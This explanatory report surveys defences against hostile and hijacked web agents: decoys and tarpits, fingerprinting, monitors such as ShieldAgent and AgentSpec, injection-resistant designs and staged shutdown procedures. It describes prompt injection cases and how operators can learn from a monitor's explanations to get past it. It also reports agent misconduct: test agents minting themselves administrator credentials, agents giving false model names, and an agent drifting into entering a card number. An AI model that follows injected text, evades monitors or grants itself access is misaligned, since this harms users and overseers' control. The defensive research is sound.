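Mantis, an early system of this kind, combined decoys with prompt injection (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024, *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*). Its decoys were fake services with obvious weaknesses, including a file server that accepted anonymous logins and a web login page open to SQL injection, a common attack in which the visitor types database commands into a form. Mantis sent its own injected instructions only after the agent had exploited the decoy. This delay served to confirm that the visitor was an attacker, since an innocent visitor would rarely break into a login page. Pasquini and colleagues also found agents easier to manipulate once they had made some progress towards their goal.

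In its passive mode, Mantis led the agent into a tarpit, an endless series of pointless actions inside the fake system. It also made the model process more data at each step, to raise the operator's costs. Mantis was more than 95% effective in tests that counted a success only when the attack failed and the defender's sabotage worked. The attacking agents ran on models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and developers have since trained models to resist injected instructions.

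Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, rely less on injection. Most of their 15 techniques exploit other weaknesses of language models, such as their biases, limited memory and ways of splitting text into tokens. Some cloak real assets with misleading information, others plant honeytokens designed for language models, and others trap the agent in loops. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the agent follows false leads, uses up its token budget and reports incorrect findings to its operator. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues protected all 11 machines they tested, but these were capture-the-flag machines, which are practice targets for hackers and much simpler than a company's network. Their open-source tool, CHeaT, inserts the traps automatically.

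WebCloak, a defence from 2026, is closer to the university's problem because it protects the content of web pages from scraping by agents. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) summarises its two methods as "dynamic structural obfuscation and semantic labyrinths". The first keeps changing the structure of the page code, so that an agent has trouble finding the address it wants. The second, as the name suggests, uses the meaning of the text to mislead the model. WebCloak therefore makes extraction harder from the first page, without the contact and confirmation that a decoy needs. A site that serves confusing code to every visitor has to make sure it still works with screen readers, which also depend on that code.

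### Diverting the attack to a copy

The defender can let the agent continue on a copy of the target instead of delaying it. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea from systems that security researchers designed in 2005 and 2014 for other attackers.

Before any attack, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 prepare the defence. One reads the application's code and lists up to ten places where an attacker is likely to strike. The other uses the list to design fake pages, hints that lead to them, and honeytokens. The plan then stays fixed. During an attack, ordinary software called a router follows it and treats each visitor as normal, suspect or confirmed:

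1. A visitor starts as normal, and the router sends its requests to the real application.

2. A request that resembles an attack, or a burst of requests for pages that don't exist, makes the visitor suspect. Its requests still go to the real application.

3. A visitor becomes confirmed by opening a decoy, using a honeytoken, or sending an attack to one of the predicted places. From then on the router sends every new request to a separate copy with its own storage and a fake secret.

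Roh and colleagues tested the system on CVE-Bench, a set of 40 web applications with known critical vulnerabilities, and on 20 new tasks that had not been used to design the system. The attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and espionage groups had already used in real intrusions. Each received the application's address and a list of possible goals but no description of the flaw.

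| Attacker and tasks | Real target compromised without defence | Real target compromised with fixed plan | Attack worked only on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 40 tasks | 26 | 5 | not recorded |
| ARTEX, same 40 tasks | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 | 12 |

The Opus 4.8 result is less independent, because Roh and colleagues developed the defence on those tasks with that attacker, and the same model planned the defence. The zeros for ARTEX also need some caution, because only 31 of its 40 defended runs on CVE-Bench were valid, so the 95% confidence interval for the true compromise rate reaches 11.2%.

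Roh and colleagues also tested a version in which a language model added new decoys during the attack and the router had extra rules. Across both versions, ARTEX's attack succeeded on the copy in about half of the runs while the real target stayed intact. In those successful attacks, ARTEX found a flaw, exploited it and reached its goal on a system that contained nothing of value. Decoys that merely confused the agent would have reduced the number of successful attacks overall. Roh and colleagues describe the result as moving the attack rather than stopping it.

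An agent diverted to a copy of the system continues its run to the end, so diversion is not a halt. While it lasts, diversion protects the people whose data the real system holds as well as a halt would. But the agent's operator now has a method that works against the software, and can use it on another organisation that runs the same version or return to the first one under a new identity. The defender, in turn, can watch the exploit on the copy and repair the flaw. Blocking the agent as soon as it is confirmed would end its access sooner but teach the defender less. Roh and colleagues did not test a router that blocks confirmed visitors, so their results cannot show whether diversion protects the target any better than blocking does.

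Diversion can also give the operator false information. ARTEX reported a planted secret as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid defended runs, and in 20 of those 30 it had no working exploit. In five runs it called one item a decoy but still reported another planted secret as real. Opus 4.8 never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

### Exposure before confirmation

An attacker's requests reach the real application until the router confirms it as an attacker. With the fixed plan, the router took a median of six requests and 27 seconds to confirm ARTEX on CVE-Bench. In two of the 31 valid runs, requests carrying an attack reached the real application before confirmation, though neither compromised it. Opus 4.8 obtained the real secret before confirmation in one of its five successful attacks.

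The agent that studied the code often missed the actual flaw, naming the vulnerable component in 22 of 39 plans on CVE-Bench. The misses included six applications that ARTEX had compromised without the defence. The router still caught ARTEX in all six, because it probed widely and hit a decoy or attacked another place the plan had predicted. An attacker who already knew the flaw could go straight to it and might never touch anything else.

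An agent copying the staff directory is harder to catch in time. Its requests contain no attack, so it looks like any other visitor until it opens an invented profile. After confirmation, the university could serve it a directory of invented people. The operator would end up with a list that starts with real people and switches to invented ones, without knowing where the switch happens.

The router also has to recognise the same visitor from one request to the next. This was easy in the experiments because each attacker had its own connection point. On a public site, the router would need to rely on a network address or session, and an attacker who changed either would be treated as a normal visitor again. Roh and colleagues ran a harmless crawler after every defended run, and the router never confirmed it as an attacker. But the crawler only followed links and did not log in, search or upload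 files. The router also never moves a confirmed visitor back to the real site, so a student confirmed by mistake could enrol in a course on a fake university website.

### Identifying the model and the harness

A defender who knew which model was attacking could choose the context bomb or halt text that works best on it. Identifying software from traces of its behaviour is called fingerprinting. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) designed fake services that require an agent to reveal such traces before it can get something useful for its task.

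One trap is a server that appears to hold keys for installing software at electrical substations. To open a session, the agent must enter the name of its model. To get the keys, it must also write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment. Both requirements look like ordinary procedure, and neither includes an instruction to abandon the task.

Agents often give false model names at first, typically those of older models that providers have withdrawn. The trap rejects names on a list of common fakes, and Pasquini and colleagues treat the first name it accepts as the answer. This method identified the model correctly in 89% of runs across three traps.

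If there is no acceptable name, they turn to the agent's writing. They convert each text into a vector that records how often short sequences of characters occur, giving more weight to rare ones, and average the vectors from a run into a fingerprint f. Each known model has a template T, the average fingerprint of its earlier runs. With μ as the average of all the known fingerprints, the method picks the model whose template points in the most similar direction:

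chosen model = the one with the highest cos(f − μ, T − μ)

Writing alone identified the correct model out of 15 in about half of the runs. Name and writing together did so 90–92% of the time on the two traps that collected both.

An operator can defeat the first part by telling the agent to give a false name. When Pasquini and colleagues did this with six models, the agents gave the assigned name in 92% of runs. The method still identified the right model from the agents' writing in 77% of runs, but it already had samples from the same models, harnesses and task. Asking for the name through prompt injection worked much worse, producing a true name in none of 30 runs and leading some agents to recognise the trap.

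A trap can help identify which harness an agent is using. Some harnesses shorten passwords and keys before the model sees them, each in its own format, so a shortened key that comes back in a later request can indicate which harness sent it. Harnesses also differ in how long they wait for a slow reply. A trap that combined such clues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. Knowing the harness could help a site owner decide whether to put halt text in hidden page code or on the visible page, since harnesses capture pages differently.

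These methods are not yet ready for choosing a response during an attack. Pasquini and colleagues analysed the traces only after collecting them, and an agent has to write several documents before there is much to analyse. An ordinary website also has no plausible reason to ask a visitor for a risk assessment. It can record clicks and timings, and Pasquini and colleagues cite a study by Lugoloobi and colleagues that identified the model behind a browsing agent from these alone, across 14 models. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* describes AgentShield, which uses changing forms to measure mouse movement, the length of key presses and how quickly a visitor reacts to each field. But identifying the software reveals little about the purpose of the visit, because the student and the person copying the directory may well use the same model in the same browser.

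### Striking back

Some traps also attack the machine running the agent. In its active mode, Mantis used the injected instructions to make the agent open a reverse shell, a connection that let the defender run commands on the attacker's computer, whether to gather evidence or shut down the operation. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues also got agents to run untrusted code, which could give a defender similar access.

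This would be an enforced stop, one of the few a site owner has against a hostile operator. But laws against hacking generally prohibit accessing another person's computer without permission, and being attacked does not usually give the victim that permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Lee and colleagues invoked against agents in one of their legal notices, could apply to a site owner who struck back. The developers of Mantis acknowledged the legal and ethical difficulties and tested it only on isolated machines. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini and colleagues write that such methods are not generally applicable because they can count as hacking back.

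The machine may also belong to someone innocent. If a planted comment has hijacked a student's agent, the reverse shell opens on the student's laptop. An attacker may work from a rented server that other customers share, or from an earlier victim's computer. A decoy can provide strong evidence that an agent is doing harm, but it cannot identify the computer's owner, who may be in a country with different laws.

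## Monitors that judge a run while it happens

Site owners use halt text and decoys because they cannot access the agent's software. Whoever controls that software, or the service that runs the model, can use a monitor to inspect the run as it happens. An honest operator can add a monitor to the harness, and the maker of a browser agent can build one in for every customer. A hostile operator can avoid monitors by running both the harness and the model privately.

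Blocking an action does not halt the run unless the monitor's verdict also triggers something that ends the agent's loop. *OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, includes a monitor that blocks a proposed action, briefly explains why, and lets the agent propose another from the same screen. This works well for a hijacked agent, which can drop the attacker's instruction and return to the user's task. But a hostile operator can use the explanations to learn what the monitor will accept.

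### What the monitor examines

A monitor can examine the user's request, the incoming page, the proposed action or the whole run. Wu and colleagues measured where in the loop six open-source harnesses stopped attacks. For each stage, they calculated the share of still-active attacks that it stopped, excluding tasks the agent was unable to perform anyway. Few of these defences were purpose-built monitors, and most were side effects of how developers had designed the harness and worded its prompts, but the figures still indicate where a check could find evidence of an attack.

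A check on the request runs before the agent opens any page. It can block an order to copy the staff directory while the university's data is still safe, although a refusal this early is not a halt. In the Agent-E harness, a language model first interprets the user's goal and can return a signal that ends the task. This stage stopped 82.71% of malicious requests. A similar stage in Skyvern 2.0 stopped only 8.13%, and harnesses that passed the request on unchanged stopped none at this point. The interpreter's instructions explain part of the gap. When Wu and colleagues gave Agent-E Skyvern 2.0's less detailed instructions, the share it stopped in a sample of 100 tasks fell from 75.61% to 53.85%.

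The request is also the part of the run that a hostile operator controls completely, so a jailbreak such as the wedding planner's can get past the monitor as well as the model. If a page hijacks the agent later, the original request was legitimate, so the monitor correctly approved it.

A monitor can check the incoming page after the browser captures it and before the model reads it. The simplest check considers only where the text came from. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, gives the example of an allowlist, which restricts an agent to web addresses that its operator trusts. An allowlist would not stop a comment planted on the university's own site. Other checks look for injected instructions in the text, but according to the survey, they often raise false alarms and miss attacks.

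Agent-E extracts only the text and elements that seem relevant to the task. It stopped 78.99% of injections and deceptive page designs at this stage, while none of the four harnesses that used screenshots stopped more than 16%. The filter may account for only a small part of this difference. When Wu and colleagues exposed every page element to Agent-E's model, the share stopped in a sample of 100 attacks fell from 56.94% to 50.70%.

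A page can also cause harm without containing any suspicious text. Some of the pages Wu and colleagues tested, such as a course-selection form with a credit card number field, had no injected instruction or deceptive message. Agents sometimes filled in the field as if the form required it. In one harness, these plain pages led to unsafe actions in 41.27% of tests of deceptive design, compared with 36.30% for pages with explicit deceptive content. The researchers suggest that phrases such as "ignore previous instruction" can trigger a model's safety training, while an ordinary-looking field does not. Page checks help even less against a hostile operator, because the staff directory is a genuine page.

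The proposed action is the last thing a monitor can examine before something changes. The monitor in *OSGuard* receives the user's original instruction, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The six harnesses that Wu and colleagues tested had almost no protection at this stage. Four used fixed rules to convert the model's choice into a browser operation, and these stopped no attacks. The other two used a language model, which stopped about a quarter of the malicious requests that got this far, but less than 5% of the attacks that came from web pages.

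The zeros reflect missing checks, so they are weak evidence of how well a dedicated monitor would do. The results for the other two harnesses suggest a harder problem, which is that by the time an attack reaches execution, the agent has broken it into ordinary operations that each look legitimate on their own, such as clicking a button or filling in a visible field. For example, the click that opens the 1,400th staff profile looks the same as the click that opened the first. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend checks at execution only as a fallback.

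Judging an action without its context can also cause false alarms. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested monitors for robots. One of them, EMBGuard, had a false-alarm rate of 26.76% when it checked the text of the robot's detailed plan and 18.06% when it worked at the earlier perception stage. This is probably because the verbs in a detailed plan sound more dangerous out of context. Adding the robot's camera image lowered the rate for plans to 18.12%, but it also diluted the signs of danger and let more attacks through.

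A monitor that follows the whole run can tell whether an agent is opening its first profile or its 1,400th. *MobileGrail* (2026) presents such a monitor for agents that operate phone apps. At each step, the monitor receives the screenshot, the proposed action and a compact record that it keeps updated, but not the agent's prompt or reasoning. It may start blocking once the agent proposes an action that no legitimate reading of the request explains, and it must block the action that would commit the violation.

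Suppose a student asks an agent for one professor's office hours. The agent finds them, but then opens hundreds of other profiles and fills in a message to an outside address. Opening the profiles may not break any rule, but nothing in the student's request explains it, so the monitor can already block the run, and it must do so before the agent sends the message.

*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) takes a similar approach with a guard called SkillSonar, which compares each action with the request, the history and any skills the agent has loaded. Skills are packages of instructions for particular jobs. SkillSonar is itself a skill, so its developers could add it to two existing agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, without changing the software that runs them. However, the agent has to follow SkillSonar's instructions for the guard to work, so any resulting halt is a requested stop.

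Checking a run after every tool call slows the agent down, so *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) judges the run once, just before the agent replies to the user. This keeps the delay low, but by then the agent may have already sent emails or submitted forms, and the monitor can only withhold the reply.

Whenever a monitor compares a run with the user's task, it needs the user's own words. In Agent-E, Wu and colleagues found that one model sometimes summarised an injected instruction into the plan, which another model then treated as a trusted order. When they also gave the planning model the user's original instruction, the share of page attacks it stopped rose from 19.35% to 43.59%. But if the operator asked for the whole directory, every step of the run matches the task, so the monitor has to judge the task itself as well as whether the agent is following it.

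### Rules, classifiers, second models and activations

Some policies are easy to turn into exact rules. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical study of runtime monitors, uses three examples:

- After the user revokes access, send nothing further. The monitor only has to remember whether the user has revoked access.
- Never let transfers to one recipient exceed a daily cap. The monitor needs a running total and a trustworthy clock.
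- Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. The monitor has to recognise personal data, and it can get that wrong.

Most of the harm web agents do is like the email example. A rule can count profiles exactly, but something else has to decide whether a page contains personal details or whether a form collects more information than it should.

A classifier learns to make such decisions from labelled examples. It can be much smaller than the agent's model, and *MobileGrail* aims for one small enough to run on a phone. A classifier is weak against attacks unlike any in its training examples.

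A second language model can apply a policy written in ordinary language and take more context into account. It adds a model call to each check, and if it reads the page, the page's author can try to mislead it too. But a separate model that judges each attempt afresh would not inherit drift in the agent's own judgment, which Wu and colleagues observed in one run of Skyvern 1.0. The agent was filling in a job application that also asked for a credit card number. Its prompt told it throughout not to provide sensitive information, and at first it refused to enter the number. It then failed to notice that the form had gone through and kept trying. Over these attempts it went from calling the field unsafe to calling it irrelevant, and finally treated it as necessary and entered the number.

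A monitor can also read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise activation patterns that accompany harmful work. A probe adds little computation because the model produces the activations anyway. But it requires access to the model's internals, which the provider has and its customers generally do not.

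| Decider | Added delay | Who can use it | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Milliseconds | Harness owner, browser maker or provider | Harm that nobody wrote a rule for |
| Trained classifier | Usually short | Harness owner, browser maker or provider | Attacks unlike its training examples |
| Second language model | Seconds or more | Anyone above who can pay for the extra model calls | Text that misleads the monitor as well |
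| Activation reading | Usually short | Whoever runs the model | Harm that the probe's training did not cover |

### AgentSpec: rules written in advance

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules that constrain an agent. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check is a list of conditions that must all hold for the rule to apply. The enforcement can stop the run, ask the user, carry out a predefined action, or have a language model reconsider the step.

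In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. The rule triggers before any transfer and checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family. If so, the agent has to ask the user before continuing. The transfer to Bob goes through without interruption, but a transfer to a new colleague with the same name requires approval. An honest operator could write a similar rule for the staff directory that triggers when the agent is about to open a profile, checks whether it has already opened 20, and stops the run if it has.

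The software attaches to LangChain, a common framework for building agents, and intercepts the function that runs each turn of the agent's loop. It can intervene before an action, after the agent observes the result, and when the agent finishes. The rules run outside the model, so the stop command doesn't depend on the model obeying it.

Wang and colleagues tested the rules on agents that write code, control household robots in simulation and drive simulated cars, but not on web agents. The coding test had 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files or installing untrusted software. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The researchers' headline figure is over 90%, which matches the counts only if two categories are excluded. In those categories, which account for 58 cases, the agent's code turned out not to contain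 the flaw the instructions had asked for. Without them, the rules flagged 91%.

The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they could do no harm. About 17% of the alarms were unnecessary, even though every instruction in the test was risky. The test included no ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't measure the false-alarm rate in normal use.

The robot test included both hazardous and safe tasks. The rules cut the robot's completion rate on hazardous tasks from as much as 78.57% to zero in all ten categories, and lowered its success rate on safe tasks from 58.62% to 54.26%. One rule, which stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, covered 96 hazardous situations.

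Speed is the clearest advantage of this approach. Loading a rule took about 1.4 milliseconds, and checking its conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds. The coding agent averaged 25.4 seconds per task, so the delay was negligible unless a rule called a language model or waited for the user.

Someone has to write the rules, though, and Wang and colleagues based theirs on descriptions of the same types of risk that the tests covered. They also had OpenAI's o1 model generate rules from examples, and these caught 87.26% of the risky code in cases the model had not seen. Some failed because they protected only the files named in the examples. For the robot, 95.56% of the alarms from the generated rules were correct, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the unsafe cases. One generated rule banned all pouring, including watering a plant.

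On the web, the hard part would be writing the rules' conditions. A rule can easily trigger on a click, but the harness may describe that click only as an operation on a numbered button. Detecting that the button submits a credit card number to a stranger requires a component that can interpret the page.

### ShieldAgent: a model that checks written policies

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses language models for that understanding and formal logic to apply the policy. Before any run, GPT-4o extracts rules from documents such as the EU AI Act or a company handbook and translates them into logical statements about states and actions. It then splits vague rules into precise ones and merges duplicates. The system groups the rules by the action they concern and gives each a weight learned from examples of safe and unsafe actions. The weights matter because some extracted rules are wrong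 or unimportant, and enforcing every rule without exception would cause many false alarms.

During a run, ShieldAgent checks each action in five steps:

1. It identifies the type of action, such as deleting data or buying a product, and retrieves the relevant rules.

2. It plans how to find out whether each condition in those rules is true, drawing on plans that worked for similar actions before.

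3. It carries out the plan by searching the run's history, asking a model yes-or-no questions, or sending content to a moderation service.

4. It runs code that checks whether the action would break each rule.

5. It combines the results into a verdict, and reports which rules the action would break and why.

The verdict compares the proposed action with taking no action:

safe if P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

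The probability of each outcome is proportional to exp(the total weight of the rules it obeys), and ε is a threshold that the user can adjust. Suppose that opening another staff profile would break a rule with a weight of 2, doing nothing would break no rules, and these are the only two outcomes. Opening the profile has a probability of about 0.12 and doing nothing has a probability of about 0.88. The difference is −0.76, which is below a threshold of −0.1, so ShieldAgent marks the action unsafe. If the rule had a weight of only 0.1, the difference would be −0.05 and the action would pass.

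To test the system, Chen and colleagues collected about 3,000 recorded runs of a web agent on six sites, including a shop, a forum and a map service. They produced the unsafe runs with two known attacks, one that plants false examples in the agent's memory and one that manipulates elements of the page. Human reviewers checked the labels. All the monitors received the same policies.

| Monitor | Accuracy | False-alarm rate | Seconds per run |
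|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o given the full policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 6–7 |
| GPT-4o asked about each rule in turn | 82% | 15–18% | 75–80 |
| GuardAgent, an earlier system | 81–85% | 11–14% | 59–62 |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 31–34 |

The ranges cover the two attacks. Asking about every rule separately made GPT-4o more accurate but more than doubled its false alarms, because one wrong answer was enough to flag a run as unsafe. ShieldAgent mostly avoided this problem, with an average false-alarm rate of 4.8%. Chen and colleagues also report a recall of 90.1%, but this is the share of broken rules the system identified, not the share of unsafe runs it caught.

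ShieldAgent also ran alongside a working agent, checking each step and giving the agent feedback. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of completed tasks in which the agent followed the policy rose from 22.8% without a monitor to 50.7% with ShieldAgent. On the map service, it rose from 67.9% to 80.5%. The monitor helped on every site, but on GitLab the agent still broke the policy in about half of the tasks it completed. Accuracy on recorded runs therefore doesn't reliably predict how much harm a monitor will prevent, at least when it advises the agent instead of ending the run.

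Half a minute is also a long wait while browsing, though delay varies greatly between designs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* measured how much monitors slow a robot on safe tasks. The latency ratio was 4.7 for one system and 20.4 for the slowest.

### What the makers of browser agents deploy

Commercial products combine several kinds of check. OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent launched in January 2025, had a monitor that paused the run if something on the screen looked like a prompt injection. Operator also required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email. Anthropic's browser extension uses classifiers to detect injected instructions and requests the user's permission before risky steps such as purchases. Google added a second model to Chrome to check whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. This model receives a description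 of the action but not the page's text, so an attacker has no direct way to give it instructions.

These safeguards assume that the user is honest, and supervision adds nothing if the person watching wants the directory copied.

Wu and colleagues independently tested two commercial systems that developers can build on, Claude Computer Use and Gemini Computer Use. They ran the same attacks as on the open-source harnesses and kept each system's default settings.

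| Share of attacks that succeeded | Claude Computer Use | Gemini Computer Use | Open-source harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests from the user | 9.59% | 1.45% | 27.34% |
| Instructions injected into a page | 16.67% | 14.29% | 33.54% |
| Deceptive page designs | 22.12% | 25.51% | 35.27% |
| All attacks | 16.85% | 15.14% | 32.55% |

Both systems did about twice as well as the open-source average. Deceptive designs worked best against both, which fits the evidence that agents struggle most with pages that contain no obvious attack. But the test measured each system as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of a monitor from the effect of the model's training. It also used the smaller, faster models Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the rates may differ for the makers' larger models and consumer browsers.

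### Baya: fixing the plan before reading the page

A designer can limit what injected text can make an agent do, instead of trying to detect the injection. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Baya that works this way. A language model turns the user's request into a Python program before it has any access to the live website, and separate software then runs the program. Text from the site can fill in the program's variables or select one of its existing branches, but it cannot add a new operation.

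For the student, Baya might write a program that searches the staff list for a name, opens the matching profile and returns the office hours. If the profile contains an instruction to copy the directory, the program treats it as ordinary text and has no step that would carry it out.

The model must be given a site's possible operations in advance, so Chow and colleagues catalogued them by hand for each site, with the inputs, conditions and possible errors of each operation. GitLab alone has 1,028 operations that software can call. Where a site offered an operation only through its visible pages, they wrote browser automation to perform it. If a program fails, the model can revise it up to three times, but it receives only restricted error messages without any content from the site.

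Chow and colleagues compared Baya with ordinary agents that choose each action after reading the latest page. One of these agents could also use Baya's catalogue.

| Average per system | Baya | Ordinary agent with catalogue | Ordinary agent, browser only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tasks completed | 77.8% | 66.7% | 55.1% |
| Injections that influenced the agent's actions | 0% | 16.2% | 25.5% |
| Time per task | 327 seconds | 87 seconds | 60 seconds |
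| Model cost per task | $0.70 | $0.34 | $0.16 |

The honest tasks came from 581 tests on four sites, and the attacks from 84 test cases on two. The attack rates for the ordinary agents count any step towards the attacker's goal. Completed attacks were much rarer. Only one combination of model, site and agent had any, at a rate of 5.6%. Baya's rate of zero is therefore a smaller improvement in completed attacks than the table might suggest. But it is stronger evidence than a zero from a monitor would be, because Baya's design gives a reason to expect the same result with untested injections.

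That reason applies only to attacks that try to add actions. A dishonest seller could use false text to make Baya choose a counterfeit product, because buying something is already part of the program. Chow and colleagues do not aim to prevent this kind of manipulation. Baya also cannot handle a request such as "find the email from my boss, and do whatever it says", where the page has to determine the actions. Each new site also needs its own catalogue, which someone has to update when the site changes.

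### WebMCP-Phalanx: separating the reader from the actor

*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models. It is designed for WebMCP, a draft web standard that lets a page offer an agent ready-made tools, such as a checkout function. Any script on the page, including an advertiser's, can register such tools, and browsers do not distinguish between scripts that run under the same site's identity. A compromised advertising script could therefore replace the shop's checkout tool or add one whose description contains hidden instructions.

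In the browser layer of WebMCP-Phalanx, each script receives a credential that lets it change or remove only its own tools. This reduced successful attempts to replace or remove another script's tool from 20 out of 20 to none. The browser also labels each tool by its origin and behaviour. A quarantined model that cannot call tools reads suspicious descriptions and results. Content that passes goes to a privileged model, which can act.

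Lee, Chang and colleagues added the defences one at a time and attacked each version 80 times, through a tool's description and through the text the tool returned.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded through descriptions | Attacks that succeeded through returned text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Browser labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Fixed rules that remove suspicious text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
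| Quarantined model | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

The labels did almost nothing against injections because the malicious script had registered its tool properly and received a valid credential. Removing text worked less well for tool descriptions because the tool's name remained. If the name sounded essential to the task, the agent still called the tool in up to 70% of runs. With the full defence, the agent completed 56 of 80 tasks under attack, compared with 61 of 80 for an unattacked agent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

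Unlike Baya, this design still depends on the quarantined model recognising an attack. Separating that model from the tools only ensures that an instruction it reads cannot make it act. In the two attacks that still succeeded, the privileged model called a malicious tool based on its name before the check had finished. A further test by Lee, Chang and colleagues confirmed that an attacker who knew how the check worked could exploit the same gap.

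Another of their experiments shows why removing the source of an attack may not end it. A tool on one page returned text containing an instruction to make a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Deleting the tool then lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the text was still in the agent's context. When the system also marked the text as invalid, the rate fell to zero. To resume a hijacked run safely, an operator would also have to invalidate any such text in the context.

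Neither design protects against a malicious operator. Baya trusts the user's request and treats the page as the possible attacker, and WebMCP-Phalanx defends against malicious scripts on a page. If the operator asks for every address in the directory, both systems would protect that request from interference. The model that writes Baya's programs might refuse, but because of its ordinary safety training rather than Baya's design.

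Baya's design could help such an operator. Once someone had prepared a catalogue for the university's site, the program could loop through all 2,000 profiles without asking a model what to do next. In 98.2% of the programs that Chow and colleagues ran, no language model read content from the site. Halt text on the university's pages would then reach the program but not a model that could obey it.

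## Enforcing a stop from outside the model

Halt text cannot stop a program that copies a staff directory without showing the pages to a model, but whoever controls the machine can still close the program. An agent's work can extend over a browser, several logged-in accounts and other machines, so an enforced stop in one of these places may leave the others running.

### From one blocked action to every copy of the agent

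Suppose the university's finance office uses an agent to pay invoices. The agent is logged in to the bank's website and to the university's supplier records. A hidden instruction on a supplier's page hijacks the agent, which sends £4,000 to a fraudster. The office notices while the agent is preparing a second payment. The office can then take seven steps, ordered roughly from narrowest to widest.

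1. Block the next action. The harness refuses to carry out the click that would send the second payment. The loop keeps running, and the hidden instruction is still in the model's context, so the agent may try another route, such as changing a supplier's bank details.

2. End the loop. The harness stops calling the model, so the agent can't choose any more actions. Anything it started outside the loop continues, such as a download, a script on an open page, or a second agent that took over part of the job.

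3. Kill the process. The operating system closes the harness, the browser and the programs they launched on that machine. The bank's server still treats the session as open, though. If the agent sent the fraudster its session cookie, the piece of data that identifies a logged-in browser, the fraudster may be able to continue without the agent.

4. Revoke sessions and credentials. The office has the bank end the session, cancels the agent's access keys and changes its passwords. Any access that the agent created for itself can survive, such as an extra user account. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI describes a harder case. Some of its test agents found key material that earlier agents had left in shared storage. A server used that key to sign its credentials, so the agents could make themselves new administrator credentials. Cancelling the old ones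 would not have kept them out for long without a new signing key.

5. Cut the network. A firewall blocks the machine's connections, including the one to the model provider. If the office skipped step 3 and the model runs on the same machine, the agent can still work on local files. The block also fails if another server on the internal network relays the agent's requests, as one did for OpenAI's test agents.

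6. Prevent a relaunch. Organisations often start agents on a timetable or use software that restarts them after a crash. The office has to disable both and block the agent's program on that machine. The same agent may still be running on a colleague's laptop or a cloud server.

7. Find sibling agents. These include other runs with the same task or credentials, and any agent that has read the same page. Even if the office finds them all, the hidden instruction stays on the supplier's page, where it can hijack the next visitor, and so do the effects of everything the agents did before they stopped.

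The office doesn't have to follow this order. If several processes on one machine are out of control, cutting the network first may contain them all at once, though it would also interrupt legitimate work there. A site owner facing a hostile operator can do little more than part of step 4, by ending sessions and closing accounts on its own site.

### A payment that has already gone

None of the seven steps recovers the £4,000. A Gulf News opinion piece on kill switches uses a similar hypothetical payment. Stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent to another system, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, complete or still possible to stop. If it is pending, the bank may be able to cancel it. If it is complete, the office has to try to recover the money, whether or not the agent has been stopped.

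A badly timed stop can add to the damage. If the office cuts the network after the bank accepts a genuine payment but before the confirmation arrives, its records may show the payment as unfinished. A clerk who assumes it failed may pay the supplier twice. A stop also doesn't undo changes the hijacked agent has already made. If the agent replaced a supplier's account number, the next payment to that supplier will go to the fraudster, even if a person makes it and every agent is off.

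The office therefore needs a record of what the agent did, stored where it will remain after the process ends. In its guide *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI advises developers whose agents it has stopped to keep the request identifiers and tool records. The person responsible for the task should then compare the agent's actions with the intended work and review any changes it made.

### Whether the stop comes in time

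To prevent a harmful act, someone or something has to notice the problem, decide to stop the agent and shut it down before the act happens:

detection time + decision time + shutdown time < time until the harmful act

All of these times must be measured from the same moment, which for the finance office is when the agent reads the hidden instruction. Suppose the agent then takes 40 seconds to submit the fraudulent payment. This pace is realistic, since the ordinary browser agents that Chow and colleagues tested took about a minute for a whole task. The other times in this example are also hypothetical.

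| | Automatic stop | Stop that a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Decision | 0.1 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Shutdown | 1 second | 1 second |
| Total | 4.1 seconds | 4 minutes 4 seconds |
| Result | 36 seconds to spare | Over 3 minutes too late |

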